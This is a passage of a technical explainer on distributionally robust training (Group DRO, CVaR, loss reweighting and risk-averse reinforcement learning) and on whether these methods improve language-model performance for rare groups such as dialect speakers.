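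Some of the other gains on images look larger than they are, because early stopping and the strong penalty made average training much worse for the rare groups. When a model can't fit all its training data, average training sacrifices accuracy on the groups that count least in the average. On Waterbirds, early stopping cut the worst-group accuracy of average training from 60.0% to 6.7%. In a fairer comparison, with each method tuned separately for worst-group accuracy, group DRO beat average training by 27.7 points on Waterbirds, 41.1 on CelebA and 11.3 on MultiNLI. Sampling every group at the same rate achieved most of the gain on the images but none of it on MultiNLI.

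*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also found that Group DRO improved average accuracy across groups on most of its image datasets, though two newer methods usually improved it more. On one artificial dataset, the original model got nearly all the minority examples wrong, and Group DRO corrected about half of them.

### Why small groups do worse on new cases

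A group's generalisation gap is the difference between its training and test performance. When trained to convergence on MultiNLI, the Group DRO model correctly classified at least 99.0% of the training examples in every group, but only 66.4% of the test examples in the worst group. Early stopping narrowed the gap, lowering worst-group training accuracy to 83.3% and raising worst-group test accuracy to 77.7%.

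A model can fit 56 photographs by memorising details of each one, which doesn't help with new photographs. To fit thousands before training stops, it has to rely more on features that they share. If the training set contains only a few dozen conversations in a rare dialect, the model could memorise those too, which wouldn't help with new conversations in that dialect.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an allowance for the expected gap to each group's loss:

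$$\min_\theta\max_g\left\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant that the developer chooses by trial. With $C=2$, the best value in their Waterbirds experiment, the allowance is 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for one of 3,500. The adversary therefore keeps favouring the small group until its training loss is about 0.23 below that of the large one.

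With the strong penalty, the allowance raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, though average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps varied less between groups, the gain was only 1.1 points. At $C=4$ on Waterbirds, results improved for the smaller groups but worsened for the larger ones. The allowance changes only how the adversary weights the groups, not the gradient within any group, so it can't help once the model fits every example and all the gradients are close to zero.

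On MultiNLI, stronger penalties gave BERT the same or lower worst-group accuracy, so Sagawa and colleagues didn't test the allowance there. For language, their evidence for regularisation comes mainly from early stopping.

Even a well-regularised model can fail if the few training examples don't represent the group. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) removed blond men wearing glasses from the CelebA training data, then tested on blond men who were wearing them. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original split. Their own method, which also lets the adversary change the network's internal representation of each example by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, reached 72.1%. A dialect sample drawn from one city or age group could leave a similar weakness,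 and a test set from the same source would not reveal it.

Jo and colleagues also corrected a known error in Waterbirds, where three species of landbird are labelled "waterbird". The correction raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%, eliminating more than a third of the apparent worst-group error.

### The theorem on reweighting

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical explanation for the results at convergence. It covers every method that trains on a weighted sum of the losses, whether the weights are fixed or change at each step. These methods include Group DRO, CVaR and DORO.

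Take a linear model that predicts $\langle\theta,x\rangle$ for an input $x$, and suppose that it has more parameters than there are training examples. With half the squared error as the loss, a weighted gradient step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\big(\langle\theta^{(t)},x_i\rangle-y_i\big)\,x_i .$$

Each training step changes θ by a sum of multiples of the inputs $x_i$, and the weights affect only the size of each multiple. The total change $\theta^{(t)}-\theta^{(0)}$ therefore stays in the span of the inputs (the set of all such sums), however many steps the training takes. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point that training can reach this way fits all the examples, so any weighting that brings the training loss to zero ends at that point.

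A linear model with three parameters and two training examples shows how this works. The majority example has the input (1, 0, 1) and the target 3, and the minority example has the input (0, 1, 1) and the target 0. The parameters (3 − c, −c, c) fit both examples for any number c. But training that starts from zero can reach only parameters of the form (a, b, a + b), and the only ones of that form that fit both examples are (2, −1, 1). If the minority example has 100 times the weight, the model fits it sooner, but training still ends at (2, −1, 1).

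Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with a linear model and six images of handwritten digits, five of a 0 and one of a 1. Average training, training with fixed weights that balanced the two digits, and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

### From linear models to neural networks

The proof extends to very wide neural networks. When such a network starts from suitable random parameters, each parameter needs to change only slightly to fit the data, so the network behaves almost like a linear model. The span argument applies to this model's inputs, which are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters at the start of training. For squared loss, the difference between the predictions of a reweighted network and one trained on the average loss shrinks towards zero as the width grows, on new inputs as well as the training data.

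A weak penalty on large parameters doesn't change the conclusion. If the penalised network has a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised average training by at most an amount of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. In the experiment with six digits, the three methods still reached the same parameters with a small penalty. They reached different parameters when the penalty was 100 times as large, which also kept the training loss well above zero. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, where strong penalties helped only when they prevented a perfect fit.

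Cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, approaches zero without ever reaching it, so a linear classifier's parameters keep growing and only their direction settles. That direction gives the maximum-margin classifier, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples on both sides. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why weighting examples differently can't move this boundary. Giving an example a weight of 10 is the same as including ten copies of it, and copies don't change which examples are nearest.

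### What the theorem assumes

The most important assumption is that training continues until the loss is almost zero. Zhai and colleagues prove that training with a small enough learning rate reaches this point if each example's weight settles at a value above zero. Group DRO's weights settled this way in their experiment. Hard CVaR doesn't meet the condition, because it gives zero weight to every example outside the tail and the tail can keep changing.

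For linear models with squared loss, this exception doesn't exempt CVaR. CVaR is never lower than the average loss, so training that drives CVaR to zero also drives the average loss to zero, and the span argument then applies to any sequence of weights. The proof needs positive weights only to show that training reaches zero loss. But the proofs for wide networks and for classification rely on positive weights, so they don't cover hard CVaR.

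Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, points out that the final model depends on which examples are in the training set. A filter that deletes dialect text can therefore change the final model even when changing that text's weight would not, as long as the weight stays positive. Adding new examples can also change the final model.

The final model also depends on where training starts. A pretrained language model begins fine-tuning with a lot of relevant knowledge, and better pretraining could improve its answers for a rare group even if reweighting the loss during fine-tuning has no effect.

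Real networks can also depart from the theory because their internal features may change a lot during training, whereas the proof holds only if those features stay almost fixed. Zhai and colleagues could not extend the result to cross-entropy without a penalty, even for wide networks, because the linear approximation breaks down as the parameters grow. The gain at convergence on Waterbirds therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

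### Why weights can help early

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, analyse training before its end point in a simplified two-layer model, where each common class has $R$ times as many examples as each rare one. When trained on the average loss, the model learns to tell the common classes apart about $\sqrt R$ times sooner than the rare ones, or about three times sooner when $R=10$. If each example's weight is inversely proportional to the square root of its class size, the model learns both distinctions at the same speed, but the final model is the same as with average training.

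They observed the same order in a small image network trained on two digits with 100 examples each and two with ten each. Training on the average loss separated the common digits by step 40, but didn't separate the rare ones from each other until step 183. With reweighting, accuracy on the training images was balanced across digits by about step 70. Reweighting would therefore look very effective at step 100, but its advantage on the training images disappears with enough further training.

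The developer therefore has to choose when to stop training, which requires held-out examples from each group, and a small group may have few. Early stopping also doesn't always work. Zhai and colleagues cite large comparisons on realistic tasks in which Group DRO and similar methods did not significantly outperform average training even with early stopping.

### Weights that change a perfect fit

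Later theory shows that weights can matter even when a model fits all its training data, if they enter the loss differently. Wang and colleagues attribute the weights' loss of effect to the shape of cross-entropy. For an example that the model classifies correctly with a large margin $m$, the loss is about $e^{-m}$. A weight of 10 makes this $10e^{-m}=e^{-(m-2.3)}$, the same as reducing the margin by 2.3. Margins grow without limit during training, so a fixed reduction eventually makes no difference. If the loss falls as $1/m$ instead, a weight of 10 gives $10/m=1/(m/10)$, the same as dividing the margin by 10, which matters however large the margin is.

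For linear classifiers, the final boundary under such a loss provably depends on the weights. In the analysis, the rare class's weight should be roughly the cube of the imbalance ratio, so a class with a tenth as many examples as the other would need a weight of about 1,000. On two image datasets, the weighted version of the new loss outperformed weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy.

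*Importance Tempering* (Lu, Izzo and colleagues, 2022) keeps cross-entropy but scales the model's scores inside it. A rare group gets a smaller scaling factor, so the model needs a larger margin on that group to reach the same loss. In the paper's theory, the factor is proportional to the square root of the group's size, so a group with 1% as many examples as another needs a margin ten times as large.

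Lu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, after cutting five of its ten classes to 1% of the size of the others. Accuracy on the worst class rose from 21.5% to 57.2%, and average accuracy rose from 67.5% to 76.7%. But this version scales the score of each possible answer, so it works only if the rare groups are answers. For groups such as dialect speakers, who can need any answer, they say that only the features of each example can be scaled. In the same test, that version raised worst-class accuracy to only 25.9%.

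Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*, calculate the limits of such adjustments in a linear model. They give minority examples larger target values, which again forces larger margins. In a simulation with 190 majority and ten minority examples, the minority's error fell as its targets grew. Once the minority's targets were about 19 times as large as the majority's, the majority had the higher error. Larger adjustments also lowered average accuracy. A penalty on large parameters changed only the constants in their error bounds, so the adjustment can help with or without the penalty.

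These three papers show that some weighting can still help when a model fits all its training data. However, their experiments used images and simulated data, and none fine-tuned a language model to generate text.

### Which case applies to language models

The theorem's relevance to fine-tuning depends largely on how often the model sees each example. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Olmo3-7B on worked solutions to reasoning problems. They fixed training at 51,200 updates and varied the number of different samples. In the table, token accuracy is the share of answer tokens in the training set that the model ranked most probable, and the last column is average accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks.

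| Passes through the data | Different samples | Training token accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0% | 38.8% |

After 32 passes, the model had memorised its training set and did best on the benchmarks, even though its loss on held-out samples had kept rising. Developers of reasoning models therefore have a good reason to train until group weights lose most of their effect. But the benchmarks don't measure how well the model serves different users, and much of the gain came from learning to finish its answers. After one pass, 24% of the answers ended properly, compared with 89% after 32. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at eight passes and then got worse.

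A model can't reach zero loss in a single pass over varied text. Each text is new to the model when its loss is computed, so that loss is a fair estimate of the loss on other new text from the same source. Many prompts also have several reasonable continuations, and no model can predict which one comes next. Group weights then have a lasting effect, because training has to trade one group's loss against another's. Pretraining is usually close to a single pass, though developers repeat scarce, high-quality text. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) notes that SmolLM2, a small language model, stopped improving after about ten passes over its mathematics data.

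One training run can combine both cases. Suppose a developer draws 206,175 examples from MultiNLI, the equivalent of one pass, but takes half of them from the smallest group. The model would train on each of that group's 1,521 examples about 68 times, and on most other examples no more than once. It could memorise the rare group while its loss on the rest stayed high. Group DRO would then lower the rare group's weight because its training loss was low, even if the model still did badly on new cases from that group. Scaling up the rare group's gradients instead of resampling avoids the repetition, but each rare example then has a much larger effect on the model.

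Developers can also freeze most of the model and train only the last layer. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weighting in this setting when the last layer has too few parameters to fit every example. The loss weights do affect the final model in that case, although the frozen layers may lack features that the rare group needs.

### Group DRO in recent fine-tuning

Recent experiments suggest that noisy group losses can be as much of a problem as a perfect fit. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on 448 messages between patients and clinicians. The models had to identify each message's purpose, such as giving information or sharing a decision. The groups were nine such purposes, some very rare.

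Standard Group DRO lowered the three smaller models' average F1 score, which combines missed and wrong labels on a scale from 0 to 100, by 1.91 points for the main categories and 1.64 for subcategories. The theorem implies no change at a perfect fit, so it doesn't explain the drop. Fodeh and colleagues attribute it partly to small batches, which contain few examples from rare groups and so make the weights erratic, and partly to the reduced weight on easier groups.

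Their alternative averages each group's loss over many batches, gives extra weight only to groups that stay difficult, and never lowers the weight of the others. It improved all four models, and its average F1 score was 1.08 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning's and 2.20 points higher than standard Group DRO's. On held-out messages, its average loss per group was 21.3% lower than ordinary fine-tuning's and 14.8% lower than standard Group DRO's. These averages suggest that standard Group DRO's loss was itself roughly 8% lower than ordinary fine-tuning's, even though most of its models labelled messages less accurately.

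Smoothing helped in reinforcement learning too. In a mathematics experiment in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, the share of problems solved at the first attempt in the worst group was 33.9% with ordinary training, 37.7% with standard Group DRO and 39.6% with a smoothed version that averages each group's results over time. The standard adversary concentrated on about 12 groups and the smoothed one on about 24. The groups in both studies are kinds of task or message, so the gains show that Group DRO can help with rare or difficult content, but they don't yet show that it helps rare users.

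## When the outcome is only right or wrong

Automatic checkers and most benchmarks record only whether an answer is right, so the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for any wrong one. With this loss, CVaR never ranks a model with more errors above one with fewer, even if the model with fewer errors gets every answer wrong for a rare group.

Suppose a model errs on a share $e$ of $n$ cases. The adversary can give each of the $en$ errors a weight of at most $1/(\alpha n)$, so the total weight on errors is $e/\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1:

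$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{e}{\alpha}\right\}.$$

This formula comes from *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) and holds for any model that always gives the same answer to the same input. The formula depends on how many errors the model makes, but not on who encounters them.

Suppose a dialect group makes up 2% of users. Model A gets 4% of all cases wrong, including every case from that group. Model B gets 6% of cases wrong in every group.

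| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate for dialect speakers | 100% | 6% |
| Error rate for everyone else | 2% | 6% |
| Error rate overall | 4% | 6% |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 0.8 | 1 |
| CVaR at α = 0.02 | 1 | 1 |

Model A has a lower CVaR than Model B at every α except those small enough that the two tie. The coverage guarantee applies to the dialect group only when α is 0.02 or less, and at those values it only limits the group's error rate to at most 100%. The guarantee is informative only if the overall error rate is below the group's share. For example, a model with a 1% overall error rate can't fail more than half of the dialect cases.

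The formula also applies when developers choose between finished models. The checkpoint with the best accuracy on the worst tenth of cases is also the one with the best average accuracy, unless every checkpoint errs on at least a tenth of cases. In that case, they all tie with zero accuracy on the worst tenth.

### Theorems for DRO and for smooth losses

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove a similar result for chi-square DRO and every other version that limits the adversary by an f-divergence, a general measure of how far the reweighted data depart from the original. All errors have the same loss, so the adversary gains nothing by giving some errors more weight than others. It needs only one weight for all the errors and another for all the right answers. For chi-square DRO with budget ρ, the reweighted error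 is then

$$e+\sqrt{2\rho\,e(1-e)},$$

again up to a maximum of 1. With ρ = 0.5, it is 0.24 for Model A and 0.30 for Model B. Below the maximum, a lower reweighted error always means a lower average error. Once one model reaches the maximum, so does every model with the same or a higher error rate.

Developers can't train directly on right-or-wrong outcomes by gradient descent, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves every outcome unchanged. They use a smooth loss such as cross-entropy instead. Hu and colleagues prove two further theorems about this situation.

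One result assumes that the developer knows the true data distribution and has a model flexible enough to represent any function. It covers a class of losses that includes cross-entropy, and it applies to differentiable f-divergences, which excludes CVaR's hard cap. Under these assumptions, a model trained with DRO gives the most probable answer to every input on which the adversary puts weight, just as it would with average training. If the model favoured a less probable answer, its loss would be higher on cases where the more probable answer was correct. The adversary would then give those cases more weight, and the model would do better by switching to the more probable answer.

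If a dialect is recognisable from its wording, then with either objective this ideal model serves its speakers as well as the data allow. But if 98% of the people who type a certain question mean one thing and dialect speakers mean another, neither objective makes the model switch to the dialect speakers' meaning.

The other theorem covers finite data and any differentiable model, including a neural network, whose output is a single number, such as a score for whether a comment is toxic. Wherever DRO training can settle, training on the average of a steeper loss, one that penalises large errors more heavily, could also settle. This is because the adversary's weight for an example depends only on that example's loss, so multiplying the gradient by the weight gives the gradient of a different loss function. Under a mild condition, minimising the steeper version of a standard convex loss is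 still a way to seek the highest accuracy on the original data, but it is more sensitive to outliers.

DRO can still change a group's accuracy without contradicting this theorem. A model with limited capacity may draw a different boundary under a steeper loss, and CVaR did raise worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 12.5 points. But the theorem gives no reason to expect the new boundary to favour a rare group. The negative conclusion also applies only to accuracy. Hu and colleagues note that a steeper loss can make a model more robust when the test uses the same loss as training, as in ordinary regression.

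### Restricting the adversary to groups

All three proofs depend on the adversary being able to weight every case separately. Hu and colleagues therefore propose that developers sort the data into groups, for example by when and where they collected it, and let the adversary assign only one weight per group. For Models A and B, Group DRO would compare the highest group error rates, 100% and 6%, and select Model B. Less extreme reweighting also reverses the ranking. If the dialect's share of the weight can rise from 2% to at most 20%, the reweighted error is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.22 for Model A and still 0.06 for Model B.

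Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on several datasets, including posts from online discussion groups on 20 topics. They merged the topics into seven classes for the classifier to predict, but kept the original topics as groups. They did the same with a letter-recognition dataset. The table shows error rates in per cent, first on ordinary test data and then under the worst permitted reweighting of the groups.

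| Training | Posts: average | Posts: reweighted | Letters: average | Letters: reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 19.0 | 35.6 | 17.5 | 52.1 |
| DRO over single examples | 20.6 | 37.8 | 28.0 | 60.1 |
| DRO over groups | 23.3 | 31.1 | 34.2 | 43.0 |

DRO over single examples did worse than average training on both measures, perhaps because it is sensitive to outliers. DRO over groups lowered the reweighted error, but on the letters it almost doubled the average error. The test used the same groups as the training, so it doesn't show whether an unlabelled group would benefit.

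### Choosing between models at random

Zhai and colleagues let the adversary weight individual examples, but they train several models and pick one at random for each query. Each example then has a probability of error anywhere between 0 and 1, and CVaR is the mean of the highest of these probabilities.

Suppose five models each have an accuracy of 90% and no two of them fail on the same case. At α = 0.1, each model alone has a CVaR of 1. If the system picks one model at random, no case has a probability of error above 0.2, so CVaR falls to 0.2. Average accuracy is still 90%, because random selection only spreads the errors more evenly. Zhai and colleagues prove that a randomised model never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error.

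They use boosting to obtain models with different weaknesses, training one model after another and giving more weight each time to the cases that earlier models got wrong. They then solve a linear programme on validation data to set the probability of picking each model so as to minimise CVaR. The developer can change α later by solving the programme again, without training new models.

The experiments covered COMPAS, CelebA and two sets of small photographs. For small α, the mixtures had much lower CVaR than training on the average loss. For large α, the programme put almost all the probability on the original model, and the two methods performed about the same. The improvement levelled off after about 30 models, which took three to six times as long to train as one.

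Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the mixtures improve performance in the tail by lowering accuracy for the majority. They also warn that people can exploit a randomised system, for example by resubmitting a credit card application until it succeeds. A mixture helps a rare group only if at least one of its models serves that group well. The experiments measured CVaR over individual cases and didn't report accuracy by group.

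### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

A language model that samples its answers is already a randomised model. Suppose one model always solves six prompts out of ten and never solves the other four, while a second solves every prompt 60% of the time. Both have an average accuracy of 60%, but on the worst tenth of prompts the first has a mean success rate of 0% and the second 60%. A tail objective based on success rates can therefore give them different scores.

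Training can reduce this advantage. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models' answers often become less varied early in reinforcement learning. As the answers to a prompt become more alike, the success rate on that prompt moves towards 0 or 1, and CVaR again depends mainly on the average.

There is a further difficulty with prompts that the model always fails. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), where "group" means several attempts at one prompt. Each attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then computes its advantage,

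$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. If one attempt in four succeeds, its advantage is 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the step. Extra weight makes no difference, because any multiple of zero is zero. With a success rate of 5%, this happens on 81% of visits with four attempts per prompt and still on 54% with twelve.

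According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), GRPO approximately maximises the average of $\arcsin\sqrt{t}$ over prompts, where $t$ is a prompt's success rate. This function is about 2.3 times as steep at a success rate of 5% as at 50%, so GRPO already gives extra weight to progress on hard prompts. But it is just as steep at 95%, so the objective doesn't specifically favour the tail.

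*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and proposes training only on prompts of intermediate difficulty, because those with success rates near 0 or 1 provide little learning signal. This saves computation, but it also removes prompts from any users whom the model almost always fails.

Ren and colleagues try to recover a signal from such prompts by scoring several questions together. A bundle of five questions can score anything from 0 to 5, and their objective gives extra weight to the lowest-scoring bundles. A question that the model always fails then usually has a non-zero advantage, but this advantage depends only on how well the model did on the other questions, so the gradient for the failed question averages to zero over many samples. Bundling can therefore put more weight on questions that the model sometimes solves, but it can't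 teach the model to solve one it always fails.

### Weighting prompts by difficulty

In January 2026, researchers at Tencent applied Group DRO to prompts sorted by difficulty. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* describes two separate methods, one that reweights prompts and one that changes the number of attempts.

Both use the same ten bins. For each prompt, the program records whether at least one of eight attempts succeeded and averages the results over recent visits. Prompts with an average below 0.1 go into the lowest bin, those from 0.1 to 0.2 into the next, and so on. A prompt changes bins only when its average crosses a boundary by a set margin, so that chance fluctuations don't move it back and forth.

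To set the weights, the program keeps a running average $S_b$ of the training loss in each bin and multiplies the advantages of the bin's prompts by $e^{0.65 S_b}$, capped at 15. The rule resembles the usual Group DRO update, but it uses recent losses instead of the sum of losses over the whole run.

The other method leaves the weights unchanged and gives each prompt between two and twelve attempts, with an average of four. In the theory behind it, the best number of attempts per prompt is proportional to the square root of the gradient variance in its bin, so a bin with four times the variance would get twice as many.

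The researchers trained three Qwen3 base models on about 14,000 mathematics problems in English. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Model size | GRPO | With changed weights | With changed numbers of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion parameters | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

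The gains are about 5 to 7 points at every size, with the same average number of attempts as GRPO. The figures come from the best checkpoint of each run and have no margins of error. The hardest problems did not always benefit most. With changed weights, the smallest model's average accuracy rose from 50.6% to 63.2% on MATH 500, but only from 5.4% to 6.9% on the much harder AIME competition problems.

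The weights may explain this. Early in training, they favoured bins with higher success rates than the typical prompt had, and the researchers call the targets a "learnable frontier". Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Task GRPO* that the GRPO loss can be zero both when every attempt fails and when every attempt succeeds, so group weights based on it can fail to distinguish a group that the model fails completely from one that it has mastered. The Tencent method takes its weights from this loss, so they are a poor guide to which prompts the model serves worst.

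### Hard problems and rare users

Even a perfect measure of difficulty would pick out mostly hard problems from common users. Suppose 2% of prompts are in African American English, the rest are in standard English, and a model has the error rates that Yang measured for GPT-5.5, 12.0% in the dialect and 8.9% in standard English. Training only on the prompts the model got wrong would raise the dialect's share of training from 2% to 2.7%. The share would rise more for a language in which the model makes many more errors.

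The Tencent bins can also hide a large gap between users. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time in standard English and 30% of the time in a dialect, its chances of at least one success in eight attempts are 99.9% and 94%, respectively. Both versions belong in the top bin and get the same weight, even though a dialect speaker who asks once is half as likely to get a right answer. The study reports no results by dialect or language and leaves hidden groups to future work.

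Labels avoid this problem if the developer has them. Ramesh and colleagues label prompts by task and raise a task's weight when its mean reward is low or improving slowly. They include improvement because weights based on reward alone went almost entirely to one task at a time. They also discard prompts whose attempts all received the same reward, then draw more from the same task until it has its intended share of the batch. Without the extra draws, a task with many prompts that the model always fails would have less influence than its weight implies.

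On nine sets of puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 46.3% on its worst task, 16 points higher than with GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that also discards prompts that provide no training signal. Settings that put more emphasis on the worst task lowered average accuracy. On a more varied mix of mathematics, science questions and puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.6 points higher on its worst task than with DAPO.

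A developer could label prompts by dialect or language instead of by task, though Ramesh and colleagues didn't test this. Replacement prompts would then come from the same dialect or language, but only from prompts the model sometimes gets right. Speakers whose questions it never answers correctly would benefit only if what it learned from other prompts carried over to theirs.

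## When the tail is made of the model's own worst responses

A reward model can rank one bad answer below another, whereas an automatic checker gives every wrong answer the same score. Developers have used reward model scores to apply CVaR to the responses a language model samples during reinforcement learning, which they call risk-averse fine-tuning. The term covers two different objectives, and only one can shift training towards rare users.

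### One tail for all prompts or one for each

Let $R(x,Y)$ be the reward for a response $Y$ that the model samples for a prompt $x$. The pooled objective takes a single tail over all prompts and responses:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(R(x,Y)\big),\qquad x\sim D,\; Y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x),$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts and $\pi_\theta$ the model. The per-prompt objective takes the tail among the responses to each prompt, then averages over prompts:

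$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(R(x,Y)\mid x\big)\Big].$$

With the pooled objective, the adversary can move weight between any two responses, up to the usual cap. The per-prompt objective only lets it move weight between responses to the same prompt, so every prompt keeps its original share.

Suppose a developer samples ten responses to each of 100 prompts. Ten of the prompts come from rare users, and every response to those prompts receives a reward of −1. For each of the other 90 prompts, nine responses receive 1 and one receives 0. With α = 0.1, the objectives differ as follows.

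| Objective | Responses that count | Their mean reward | Weight on rare prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | All 1,000 | 0.71 | 10% |
| Pooled tail | The 100 responses to rare prompts | −1 | 100% |
| Per-prompt tail | The worst response to each prompt | −0.1 | 10% |

The per-prompt tail gives the rare prompts 10% of the weight at every α. It can protect a user from an unlucky sample, but it can't correct for a group getting worse answers in general. The coverage guarantee, which for rewards would keep the mean of any group this large at or above CVaR, also fails, because the rare prompts' mean is −1 and the per-prompt CVaR is −0.1.

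The pooled tail is concentrated on the rare prompts only because the bad responses to common prompts are milder. If the one bad response to each common prompt earned −2 instead of 0, the tail would contain those 90 responses and only ten from the rare prompts. The rare prompts' weight would drop back to 10%, even though their mean reward would still be −1, compared with 0.7 for the common prompts.

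Extra weight has no effect on a rare prompt as long as every response to it earns −1, just as it has no effect on a problem the model never solves. The pooled tail can help these prompts only once some of their responses earn a higher reward than others.

### Training on the lowest scores in a batch

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) takes the tail from responses pooled across prompts. At each step, the program draws 128 prompts, generates one response to each, and updates the model on only the lowest-scoring responses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* describes this objective as per-prompt, but the program can't select the worst responses to a prompt when it generates only one.

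A model trained only on its worst responses from the start would have few good ones to learn from. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore begin with a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text and narrow the tail gradually. They use the whole batch for the first 30 steps, then drop responses at a constant rate until they reach the target α, 95% of the way through training. In their film-review task the target is 0.4, so the batch shrinks from 128 responses to 52 by step 185 of 194. In the Wikipedia-comment task the target is 0.2, and the batch shrinks to 26 by step 274 of 288. The average step uses about 73% of the batch in the first task and 62% in the second, so most of the training uses a much wider tail than the stated α.

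In one of the three tasks, the model has to complete a film review positively. In the other two, it has to continue a Wikipedia discussion comment or a passage of web text without toxicity. Automatic sentiment and toxicity classifiers supply both the reward and the test score. The researchers trained GPT-2 (117 million parameters) on all three tasks and GPT-J (6 billion) on film reviews only. The table gives mean scores on the most negative or toxic test prompts, with standard deviations over three runs where available. Higher scores are better.

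| Model and task | Original model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Risk-averse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, film reviews | −2.61 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia comments | 0.35 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| GPT-2, web text | 1.66 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |
| GPT-J, film reviews | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The gains on the two toxicity tasks are clear. On film reviews, the gain for GPT-2 is only about twice its standard error, and the GPT-J result comes from a single run that reached a time limit after 70% of the training data.

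Chaudhary and colleagues also sorted the test prompts from most to least negative. The risk-averse models scored higher than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning across the range, particularly on the most negative prompts. For GPT-J, the gain was 0.40 on the most negative prompts and 0.23 on average.

The rise in the average is surprising, because training on the tail shouldn't raise the average more than training on the average does. The ordinary run may not have converged. Both methods also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, and the risk-averse version may have moved further, gaining more reward but incurring a larger penalty. GPT-2's perplexity on positive reviews rose from 44.3 to 47.4, a slight loss of fluency that would fit the second explanation.

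The most negative test prompts (those scoring below −2.8) included 1,806 openings of negative film reviews and 16 of positive ones. These prompts are hard because the model has to turn a complaint into praise, and that difficulty has little to do with whether the writer is a rare user.

The toxic prompts from Wikipedia are mostly abuse, but the published samples include a message that uses a swear word to praise someone's comment. Errors of this kind could affect some groups more than others. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that toxicity detection is more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work differently in other languages, but they report no results by language or user group.

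### A separate threshold for each prompt

In September 2026, researchers at Tulane University applied the per-prompt objective. Their program draws eight prompts at a time and samples 32 responses to each. It uses the threshold form of CVaR, but a small network predicts a different threshold η for each prompt. Training then replaces each reward $R$ with

$$\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}(\eta-R)_+ .$$

If the threshold is 0.5 and α is 0.2, rewards of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Improving a response already above the threshold brings no benefit, while any shortfall below it is multiplied by five. The network learns a threshold for each prompt such that a share α of the responses falls below it. A prompt whose responses all score badly therefore gets a lower threshold and no extra weight.

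The method also trains one model for many values of α, so whoever deploys it can choose α for each use. During training, the program draws α at random from five values between 0.1 and 0.9. The model has five sets of small adjustments to its attention layers, and another small network mixes them according to the requested α. In a model with 70 million parameters, this adds about 1% to the parameters and 8% to the training time.

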